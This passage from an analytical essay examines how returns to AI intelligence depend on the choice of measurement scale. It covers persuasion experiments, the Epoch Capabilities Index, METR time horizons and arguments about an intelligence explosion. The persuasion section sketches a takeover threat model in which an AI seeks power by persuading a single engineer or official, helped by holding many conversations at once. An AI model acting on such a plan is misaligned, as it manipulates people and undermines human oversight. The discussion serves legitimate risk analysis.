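| 99.9% | 0.9 | 6.9 | 2.3 | 0.90 |
| 99.99% | 0.09 | 9.2 | 2.3 | 0.99 |

The steps are almost equal in log odds, but the chance of 100 correct decisions rises by 0.37, then by 0.54, then by less than 0.09.

An argument from an online forum uses a scale much like log odds, on which each tenfold cut in the error rate counts as an equal step. In its example, an insurer sells policies that pay out $1 million to customers who will pay at most $100,000 each. If the insurer is 90% sure that a customer won't claim, the expected profit is zero. Raising that certainty to 99% adds $90,000, going to 99.9% adds another $9,000, and going to 99.99% adds another $900, so returns to predictive accuracy seem to diminish sharply.

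The example treats growing confidence as growing accuracy, but a better forecaster would also discover that some customers are riskier than they looked. We can correct this by assuming that 100 of 1,000 customers will claim and that the insurer sells only to those it classifies as safe. If it classifies each customer correctly with probability *a*, its expected profit is $90 million × (2*a* − 1). That is $72 million at 90% accuracy, $88.2 million at 99% and $89.8 million at 99.9%. Each tenfold cut in the error rate still adds only a tenth as much profit as the one before.

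However, this profit rises by the same $1.8 million with each percentage point of accuracy. The sharply diminishing returns come from counting the step from 99% to 99.9% as equal to the step from 90% to 99%. On either scale, the insurer's profit has a ceiling of $90 million, and at 99% accuracy it has already reached 98% of that amount.

A forum commenter replied that reliability matters much more when a single mistake is fatal. An agent that must survive 100 dangers in a row gains more from the step to 99.9% reliability than from the step to 99%. The argument's defender answered that sustained returns would require every later step to be worth as much as the one before, which isn't true for 100 decisions. But with 1,000 decisions in a row, the chances of surviving them all at 99%, 99.9% and 99.99% reliability are about 0.00004, 0.37 and 0.90, so the large gains come one step later. Returns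 can be sustained as long as there are longer tasks worth doing, which matters for how we measure AI agents.

Another reply was that a smarter agent would gain most on questions it now gets wrong. An improvement in log odds that raises the chance of success on one task from 99% to 99.9999%, which the insurer would hardly notice, would raise it on another from 1% to 99%. The agent's overall gain then depends on how many hard but solvable problems remain, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect few in geopolitical forecasting.

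## Persuasion measured against model size and compute

An AI system that predicts events no better than people do could still gain influence by being better than they are at changing people's minds. Even with no money or legal authority of its own, it could persuade people who have both to help it. Persuasion is one of the few kinds of influence that researchers have plotted against a numerical measure of an AI system, because they have run large randomised experiments on it with language models of very different sizes. The measure is usually training compute or the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

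### Compute as a stand-in for intelligence

Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The count is on a ratio scale, so "ten times the compute" has a definite meaning. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, then by six. For example, Llama3-8B has 8 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Qwen1.5-14B has more parameters, 14 billion, but took less than half as much compute because it trained on only 4 trillion tokens.

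But compute is an input, and better algorithms and training data get more out of each operation. Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, can change what a model does while adding little to the total compute. If a newer model does more with less compute than an older one, compute ranks the two in the wrong order. Compute is a plausible ordinal measure of intelligence only among models built in the same way, and even then somebody has to choose between compute and its logarithm as the scale.

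People who prefer the logarithm point out that a model's success rate on a task tends to follow a symmetrical S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, and a lopsided curve when plotted against compute itself. That makes the logarithm convenient, but we could stretch the axis again and fit a different curve to the same success rates, as Bond and Lang did with test scores. One estimate from an online forum equates each tenfold increase in compute with about 50 IQ points, give or take a factor of two. An IQ of 1,000 would then require 18 such increases. The calculation wrongly assumes that IQ points keep their meaning far above the human range.

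### Altman's logarithm

In *Three Observations*, a February 2025 post, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman adopts the logarithmic scale. His first observation is that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, mainly training compute, data and inference compute (the calculation a model does while answering). His third is that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". He concludes that there is no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future.

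Altman doesn't offer an independent measure of intelligence to compare with the logarithm, so his first observation is in practice a choice of scale rather than a factual claim. On that scale, each tenfold increase in resources counts as an equal step. His third observation depends on this choice, as an invented example shows.

| Resources | Logarithm of resources | Value | Value multiplied by | Average growth in value per added unit of resources |
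|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2 | – | – |
| 100 | 2 | 16 | 8 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 512 | 32 | 0.39% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 65,536 | 128 | 0.054% |

Exponential growth multiplies value by the same factor at every equal step. If intelligence is the logarithm of resources, the factors for successive steps are 8, 32 and 128, so value grows faster than exponentially. If intelligence is proportional to resources, the growth factor per unit of intelligence keeps falling, so value grows more slowly than exponentially. The models, spending and value are the same in both cases, and only the scale for intelligence differs.

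Combining the two observations eliminates intelligence and leaves the claim that each tenfold increase in resources multiplies value by a larger factor than the one before. Anyone could test this in money, but Altman gives no figures for value. His conclusion about investment depends on the factor continuing to grow. If each tenfold increase in spending always multiplied value by five, value would still grow exponentially with intelligence on his scale, but costs would eventually overtake it.

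Altman's second observation is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. This is partly because chips get cheaper and partly because models need fewer resources to do the same work. Under the logarithmic formula in his first observation, a model that matched last year's best with a tenth of the resources would be one unit less intelligent, even though it could do all the same things. The formula can therefore hold only for the methods available at a given time.

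The phrase "diminishing returns" ordinarily means that each added unit of compute contributes less than the last, but it has a second meaning in debates about scaling. According to Gwern's *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, people who use it there mean that results are worse than the known trends predict. A new model can show diminishing returns in the first sense and still match the trend exactly.

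### Single political messages

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 24 language models write 720 messages on ten American political issues for *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. The messages were about 150–250 words long. The team assigned 25,982 US adults to read a model's message, a message by human researchers, or nothing, and then asked how far each person agreed with a policy. The team gave all the open models the same post-training so that differences in it wouldn't hide the effect of size.

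An earlier version, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), reports that a message from a model of average size (37.9 billion parameters) moved agreement by 5.8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 2.9 points. Going from 1 billion parameters to 10 billion therefore adds as much as going from 100 billion to a trillion, although the second step takes a hundred times as many extra parameters.

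These returns diminish sharply as parameters are added, but are constant on a logarithmic scale like Altman's. The researchers added squared and cubed terms to their formula to check for a curve on the logarithmic scale, and found no evidence of one. Someone who thinks intelligence is the logarithm of a model's size could cite the same experiment as evidence that persuasion doesn't have diminishing returns to intelligence.

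The published paper describes the leading models as only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. That is hard to reconcile with the fitted line, on which a tenfold increase in size adds half the persuasive effect of an average model. It fits better with the direct comparisons, in which two models with 7 and 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo. The sizes of Opus and GPT-4 Turbo are secret, but the researchers assumed that each had at least 300 billion parameters.

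The larger models seem to have been more persuasive because they were better at writing legible messages that stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. The researchers scored each message on these three criteria. Models that averaged 2 or less out of 3 were not persuasive, and the leading models already had perfect scores. After adjusting for this score, the researchers found no significant relationship between size and persuasiveness. They inferred that models without special training in persuasion were nearing a ceiling of roughly 12 points.

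But once every message is legible and on topic, the score can't register better evidence or arguments, so a maximum score doesn't mean that persuasion has reached its limit. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance. They first concluded that further scaling "will not much increase" the persuasiveness of single messages, but in the published version they wrote more cautiously that it "may not".

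They also found that comparisons between issues depend on how the outcome is measured. Suppose doubling a model's size adds 1 point on one issue and 0.5 points on another where messages are half as effective. The return on the second issue is half as large in points, but the same as a proportion of the average effect.

### Conversations

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) moved from studying messages to studying conversations. In their experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

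This experiment separated the effect of compute from the effects of post-training and of the instructions the model received.

| Change | Points added to the persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.6 |
| A hundred times the training compute | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o's March 2025 version instead of August 2024's | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.3 |
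| The same, developers' own models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The first two rows come from a line fitted to all the models. Among open models with identical post-training, the gain from ten times the compute was slightly larger, at 1.8 points. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the gain was 0.3 points (95% interval −1.2 to 1.9), so the researchers couldn't tell whether the larger models were more persuasive.

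Both versions of GPT-4o had about the same estimated training compute but differed in their post-training. On the fitted line, gaining 3.5 points from compute alone would take about 160 times as much compute. This gives an exchange rate between post-training and compute, like the one between skill and pieces in handicap chess. The estimate is only as reliable as the fitted line, but it doesn't require a unit of intelligence.

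For the "several replies" rows, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. The persuading model wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the second model picked one. This way, a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters was as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o, which had taken an estimated 50 times as much training compute. The researchers infer that people with few computing resources could build highly persuasive systems. However, the model that picked the replies was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the combined system was far from small. Writing so many replies to use one also takes extra compute during the conversation.

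Of eight instructions, the most effective at making the model persuasive was to present facts and evidence. It worked 27% better than simply asking the model to be as persuasive as possible, while some techniques from psychology, such as framing an argument around the listener's moral values, worked worse than simply asking. Changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In Hackenburg and colleagues' preprint, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were rated accurate in fact-checking when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% when it was given other instructions. Telling a model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of making so many claims.

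Combining the most effective model, instruction and training produced an estimated effect of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. Among people who initially disagreed, the estimate was 26.5 points.

The format also mattered. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message it wrote. But Argyle and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that interaction with an AI, or a message tailored to the reader, was much more persuasive than a single generic message.

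### Debate champions and canvassers

A June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with people who are good at persuasion. In four experiments, 6,923 participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI.

The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the political issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament performers in the table were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 members of the public.

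| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement could have been due to chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

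The AI wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The implication for returns to intelligence depends on whether speed counts as part of intelligence. If it does, intelligence beyond that of a debate champion still made a system more persuasive. If speed is a separate resource, the definition of returns requires holding it equal, and at equal speed the AI had no advantage over the coached champions. The speed limit may have especially handicapped the AI, though, because it was instructed to pack in facts and the limit cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

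Across the groups of humans and AI systems, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of such claims, so each further claim seems to add less than the one before. Claims can be counted, so this finding doesn't need a scale for intelligence. But it is a correlation between group averages, and those who make more claims may differ in other ways.

The last experiment measured donations instead of ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a company that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.4 pence and the AI by 17.2 pence, nearly three times as much. In a revised version of the preprint, the increases are 6.6 and 21.3 pence.

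"Three times as much" compares increases over the control group's donations, not total donations, even though money has a true zero. If the control group gave 40 pence on average, the average donation would be about 46 pence after talking to a canvasser and 57 pence after talking to the AI, or 23% more. The ratio is also imprecise, because the 95% interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 0 to 12.8 pence. The AI's lead of 10.8 pence over the canvassers is better established, with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1 pence.

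### Whether persuasion saturates

Bocconi University's summary of the single-message experiment raised the possibility of a "persuasive ceiling". The experiment shows that making a model bigger, with everything else unchanged, is a slow way to make it more persuasive. The conversation experiment also showed slow gains from added compute. On its fitted line, doubling the leading models' effect of 10.6 points by increasing compute alone would take nearly five million times as much.

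But post-training, instructions and conversation all increased the effect without a larger model. Together they raised it above 12 points, the ceiling that the earlier work had estimated for single messages. This shows that a limit on messages written by untuned models needn't apply to persuasion in general. It doesn't refute the estimate, because the two experiments covered different countries and issues.

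The AI systems reached about 13 points. Among people, effects rose from 4.7 points for the public to 8.3 for elite debaters, with little further gain from coaching. Someone who had tested only people could have been misled in the same way and concluded that nobody could do much better than ten.

These results don't show that persuasion will keep rising. Agreement can't exceed 100, so someone who starts at 90 can move up by only 10 points. In the comparison with humans, the AI's lead was 8.7 points among participants a quarter of the way up the range of initial agreement and 3.7 points among those three quarters of the way up. Part of that difference may be due to how much room people had left to move. Hackenburg and colleagues cite theories of communication that imply hard psychological limits on how far anyone can be persuaded, but their experiments don't show where such a limit lies.

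The points are hard to translate into power. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, which might not change any votes, or that one person in ten moved from complete disagreement to complete agreement, which could decide an election. Comparisons with ordinary campaigning would help, but *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier work made them only indirectly, using the effects of political advertisements from other experiments.

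### From one conversation to influence at scale

The effects fade over time. In the conversation experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's initial effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their comparison of AI with human persuaders, in most cases five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. When the people from the donation experiment received another £1, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave. The human persuaders' effects also shrank substantially. Repeated conversations might prevent this, but nobody has tested that. Even a brief effect can matter if it comes just before a vote or an irreversible decision.

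The total effect of persuasion also depends on how many people it reaches. Participants in the comparison with humans were paid, and typically spent 14 minutes on a political conversation. Few people may choose to do that unpaid. If a conversation moves opinion by 13 points but only one voter in a hundred has one, the average opinion of all voters moves by 0.13 points. A leaflet that moves its readers by only 2 points would move the average more, by 0.2 points, if one voter in ten read it.

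In most contests for influence, the other side argues back, but none of these experiments had two persuaders argue opposite sides with the same person. If opposing effects simply subtracted from each other, two campaigns with equally good AI would leave opinion unchanged, and a campaign with AI would beat one with elite debaters by 4.6 points. Real disputes may not work this way, because hearing both sides could make people trust neither or could help the side with better evidence.

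Some experiments tested other kinds of resistance. DiGiuseppe (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 people discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT and found that attacks on its political neutrality made it less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that warnings can also help. It tested a general warning that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, and a more specific one that identified which side the model was instructed to argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not reduce its effect. Suspicion about the persuader's motives may therefore protect people better than knowing that it is a machine.

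Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that if every campaign uses the same few AI systems, influence could pass to the companies that build them, because those companies decide which positions their models will generate arguments for. Equal access for users wouldn't prevent this.

An AI system trying to take power might need only one engineer to ignore a warning, or one official to grant it access, rather than a shift in public opinion. The average change in opinion among thousands of strangers is a poor guide to how often anyone would agree to something so serious. The number of attempts also matters. If one person in 10,000 would agree, a system that could hold 100,000 conversations at once should find about ten such people even if it were no more persuasive than a human, unless someone it approached raised the alarm first.

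## Benchmark indices and the length of tasks AI can complete

Training compute measures what goes into a model. To compare what models can do, researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A benchmark score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right, which is a familiar unit, but it covers a narrow range of ability. Weak models all score close to zero, and within a few years or even months of a benchmark's release, the best models may all score close to 100%. Researchers can get around this by combining many benchmarks into a single index, or by measuring the length of the tasks models can complete.

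### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives each model one score based on its results on many benchmarks. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which applied it to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models and benchmarks link them, much as chess ratings can compare players who have never played each other.

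Each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

score = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>).

A model should therefore get 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the observed results.

A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. A model has to gain about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and about 35 points to do so on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08.

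This is the Elo formula with a benchmark in place of the opponent. On any one benchmark, a given gain in ECI points always multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. A ten-point gain multiplies the odds by about 8 on ARC-AGI and about 2 on WeirdML.

The zero and unit of the ECI are arbitrary. The predicted scores stay the same if we add 50 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve every slope. Epoch AI sets the zero and unit by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark for computer science research, has its own version of the index, with a different model at zero and ten points for each unit of log odds. The ECI is therefore an interval scale at best, and a score of 150 rather than 130 does not mean that GPT-5 is "15% more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

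An arbitrary zero and unit matter little. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) uses a similar scale to adjust the price of AI services for quality, and its price index is the same whatever the zero and unit are. Changing the zero or unit also doesn't affect whether returns diminish, but changing the relative spacing between scores can.

### Where the spacing comes from

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This linearity depends on the logistic curve in the formula, which Ho and colleagues chose partly for simplicity and partly because benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve as compute grows.

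They also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. It fitted the results about as well as the logistic curve, explaining 86.8% of the variation compared with 86.4%. But the choice between them changes the relative sizes of improvements. Suppose three successive models score 50%, 90% and 99% on one benchmark. On the straight line, the first improvement is more than four times as large as the second, because the score rises by 40 percentage points and then by 9. On the logistic curve, the second improvement is slightly larger, because the log odds rise by 2.2 and then by 2.4.

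Other benchmarks reduce this disagreement, since models near the top of an easy benchmark may be in the middle of a harder one, where the curves are more alike. Even so, no amount of overlap can fix the spacing. We can replace every capability and difficulty with its exponential, *c* = e<sup>*C*</sup> and *d* = e<sup>*D*</sup>. The formula then becomes

score = *c*<sup>*α*</sup>/(*c*<sup>*α*</sup> + *d*<sup>*α*</sup>),

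which predicts exactly the same scores. Bond and Lang made the same point about school tests. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose roughly in a straight line over time, by about 0.55 of their units a year. On the new scale, the same models improved exponentially.

People's impressions can't establish how far apart models are either. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about 1.0, yet many people found the later step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that people had got used to the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and they warn that their scores for older models are based on little data. Both explanations are plausible, but without a unit independent of the benchmarks, it isn't clear what it would mean for the impressions to be right and the index wrong.

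Some uses of the index barely depend on how its scores are spaced. One can estimate how quickly training methods improve by finding newer models that match an older model's capability with less compute. Ho and colleagues did this for ten narrow bands of capability. The compute needed fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, with a median of about 10. This estimate has a meaningful unit but is extremely imprecise.

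The index also assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than their overall capability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. If one model is better at coding and another at images, their ranking can depend on which benchmarks Epoch AI includes. The problem is worse when people and AI systems share a scale, as they must in the dispute over takeover. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* calls this "arguably quite objectionable", since some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI. Its version of the index scores four skills separately.

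### Measuring models in hours

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures their abilities in a familiar unit, time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR first estimates how long a human expert takes to complete each of its tasks, which are mostly in software. An AI model then attempts the tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which this predicted chance is 50%.

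If *t* is the human time for a task and *H* is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*H*)<sup>*β*</sup>),

where *β* determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 1, for example, a model with a horizon of one hour has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 15 minutes.

Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 50% horizon grew from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures are how long the tasks take humans, and the AI may need much less time.

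Hours are on a ratio scale, so Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon is four times as long as GPT-5's 3-hour one. But this doesn't make Claude Opus 4.6 four times as intelligent. Height is also on a ratio scale, yet we don't infer that a high jumper who clears two metres has twice the athletic ability of one who clears one metre.

Equal multiples of task length don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

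The horizon also depends on the tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to a different set.

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 24 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours | 14.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 38 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 180-fold on METR's tasks and 94-fold on WeirdML. Uncertainty in the estimates could explain much of the difference, and the two GPT-4 figures may come from different versions of the model.

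Estimates of very long horizons are particularly uncertain. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually doesn't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the results set only a weak upper limit on its horizon, and Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the suite, which METR had only just expanded, as nearly saturated.

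The expansion changed the scores of old models. METR (2026) reports that its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The ratio between GPT-5's horizon and GPT-4's therefore became 2.4 or 3.6 times as large, depending on the version of GPT-4, without any change to the models.

In November 2026, METR researchers published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people much longer, as well as more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered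 none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of people. If these people took twice as long as typical experts on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the growth rate would still be right. The error would matter more if they were slow mainly on long tasks, because METR would then overstate recent progress in particular.

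### From ECI points to hours

Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of METR's horizon rises in a roughly straight line with capability, which explains about 85% of the variation between models. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it gave a rule of thumb that 5 more points go with a doubling of the horizon. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a trend of about 15 points a year. If the rule holds, that is three doublings, or an eightfold increase in the horizon each year. The same progress can therefore look steady on the index and explosive when measured by task length.

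The rule also changes what kind of returns we see. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute always adds 5 ECI points, and a model with an ECI of 130 has a horizon of one hour.

| Compute | ECI | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 1 hour |
| 10 | 135 | 2 hours |
| 100 | 140 | 4 hours |
| 1,000 | 145 | 8 hours |
| 10,000 | 150 | 16 hours |

Returns to compute are logarithmic when measured in ECI, since each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount. They follow a power law when measured in hours, since each tenfold increase doubles the horizon. The horizon is therefore proportional to compute to the power of 0.30, because 10 to the power of 0.30 is about two. Returns diminish on both measures, but far more severely on ECI.

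If each tenfold increase added more than about 16.6 ECI points, the horizon would grow more than tenfold each time. Returns would then be increasing when measured in hours but still logarithmic, and so diminishing, when measured in ECI.

The figure of 5 points is only an illustration. Ho and colleagues estimated the effect of compute from three families of Llama models, comparing models within each family because models in a family share training methods. Combining their average estimate with their conversion into time horizons gives an exponent of about 0.62, so tenfold compute would multiply the horizon by about four. The exponents for individual families range from 0.44 to 0.74. Each family contains only four models, and nobody knows whether the relationship holds for much more capable ones.

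### Naam's ranking of diminishing returns

The futurist Ramez Naam argued in an October 2026 post on Noah Smith's blog that some kinds of diminishing returns are much worse than others. He ranks returns from super-linear (best) to sub-logarithmic (worst). In a power law with an exponent of 0.5, doubling the output takes four times the input. With an exponent of 0.1, it takes 1,024 times as much. The table applies Epoch AI's rule of thumb to his ranking.

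| Returns measured in ECI points | Effect of more input | The same returns measured in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Super-linear | Doubling the input more than doubles the gain | Faster than exponential |
| Linear | Doubling the input doubles the gain | Exponential |
| Power law with an exponent below one | Doubling the input less than doubles the gain | Eventually faster than any power law |
| Logarithmic | Each tenfold increase adds the same gain | Power law |
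| Sub-logarithmic, with gains shrinking towards zero | Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before | Eventually slower than any power law |
| Ceiling | Gains stop | Ceiling |

Every kind of returns except the ceiling looks better when output is measured in hours of task length than in ECI points. So calling returns "logarithmic" means little unless we know how output is measured.

Naam uses the ranking to argue against an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. Some people expect millions of AI agents doing research in parallel to cause one. Naam replies that adding agents speeds up work, but that the ability to solve harder problems grows logarithmically or more slowly with the number of agents, and may stop growing. He acknowledges that there is less experimental data than he would like and that the returns may change.

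His conclusion about the feedback loop follows from its premises. Suppose that each doubling of software efficiency lets the same hardware run twice as many AI researchers, and that each doubling takes 20% more research than the last. If research output grows only with the logarithm of the number of researchers, each doubling of efficiency adds the same amount to output. The research required eventually grows faster than output, and progress slows. But if output grows with the number of researchers to the power of 0.30, each doubling of efficiency raises output by 23%, which is more than the 20% increase in the research required, so progress keeps speeding up.

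We can't switch between these two cases by choosing a different scale, because the output that matters here is research progress, measured by how quickly software efficiency doubles. Naam's experiments measure how well groups of agents solve hard problems, but he compares them with models of an intelligence explosion that use other measures. In one model, by Eth and Davidson, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. In another, by Chan and colleagues, twice as much research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Some of the very large gap that Naam finds could therefore come from comparing different outcomes. To complete his argument, he would need to show how much faster AI research goes when agents can solve somewhat harder problems.

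Other parts of his case don't have this weakness. If adding agents beyond some number solves no further problems, that is a ceiling whatever scale is used. He also reports that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. Both quantities are counts, so they don't depend on a scale for intelligence, and they imply that experiments grew roughly as token use raised to the power 0.1. They are weak evidence about research progress, though, because they don't show whether the experiments became more ambitious or how many tokens went to other work.

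In an earlier post, Naam compared time horizons on benchmarks with OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. He converted the ECI scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra into 80% horizons of about 4 and 11 hours. On OpenAI's tasks, the 80% horizon was about 15 minutes, or 16 to 44 times shorter. The 16-fold gap is four doublings, equivalent to 20 ECI points or 16 months of progress at the usual rate. That would be a modest delay if horizons on real research grew as fast as on benchmarks.

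In November 2026, however, Naam reported in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's internal horizon had grown much more slowly since June than extrapolated. The gap was widening, so it can't be treated as a fixed delay. Naam acknowledges that OpenAI's tasks differ from METR's. Both horizons are measured in human working time, so his comparison doesn't need a unit of intelligence, but it shows the danger of using one set of tasks to predict performance on another.

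### When a measure goes to infinity

Ord compares METR's horizon to the mean time between failures, which becomes infinite when a system stops making mistakes. Suppose that a system's success rate rises in a straight line from 0% to 100% over one year. It averages one mistake in every 2 tasks after half a year, one in every 10 after 0.9 years and one in every 100 after 0.99 years. The average number of tasks between mistakes approaches infinity at the end of the year, even though reliability rises at the same rate throughout.

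Ord calls an infinite METR horizon a coordinate singularity, a physics term for an infinity that comes from the choice of measure. Early mathematical descriptions of black holes contained one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it wasn't a real feature of the black hole. An infinite METR horizon would show that a system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR tests, however long they were. The system might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new. Another system might solve much harder problems of the same kind with much less compute.

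By contrast, a measure that becomes infinite does so at the same time as its logarithm, as mentioned earlier. To see why, suppose that capability *A* grows at a rate *f*(*A*). The time it takes to become infinite is

*T* = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*),

taken from the starting capability upwards. Each small piece of this integral is the time spent on one small step in capability. Replacing *A* with its logarithm gives every level a new number but doesn't change when the system reaches it, so the total time is the same. Reliability behaves differently because it squeezes an endless range of failure times into the range below 100%.

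AI systems improve in successive generations, and each generation takes time to build. Ord proves that capability can become infinite by some date only if the generation times add up to a finite total. For example, if the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years. Capability must also grow without limit, but it doesn't have to grow quickly. Generation times are measured in units of time, so one can check whether their total is finite without a scale for intelligence. Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times could shrink to zero.

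### Steps completed and attacks completed

The choice of outcome can determine when returns begin to diminish for finite tasks, too. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. One can report the average number of steps a model completes or the share of its attempts that complete all 32. The table shows how these two measures would differ for hypothetical models if every step were equally hard and each attempt ended at the first failure.

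| Chance of failing a step | Average steps completed | Attempts that complete all 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 8.7 | 3.4% |
| 5% | 15.3 | 19.4% |
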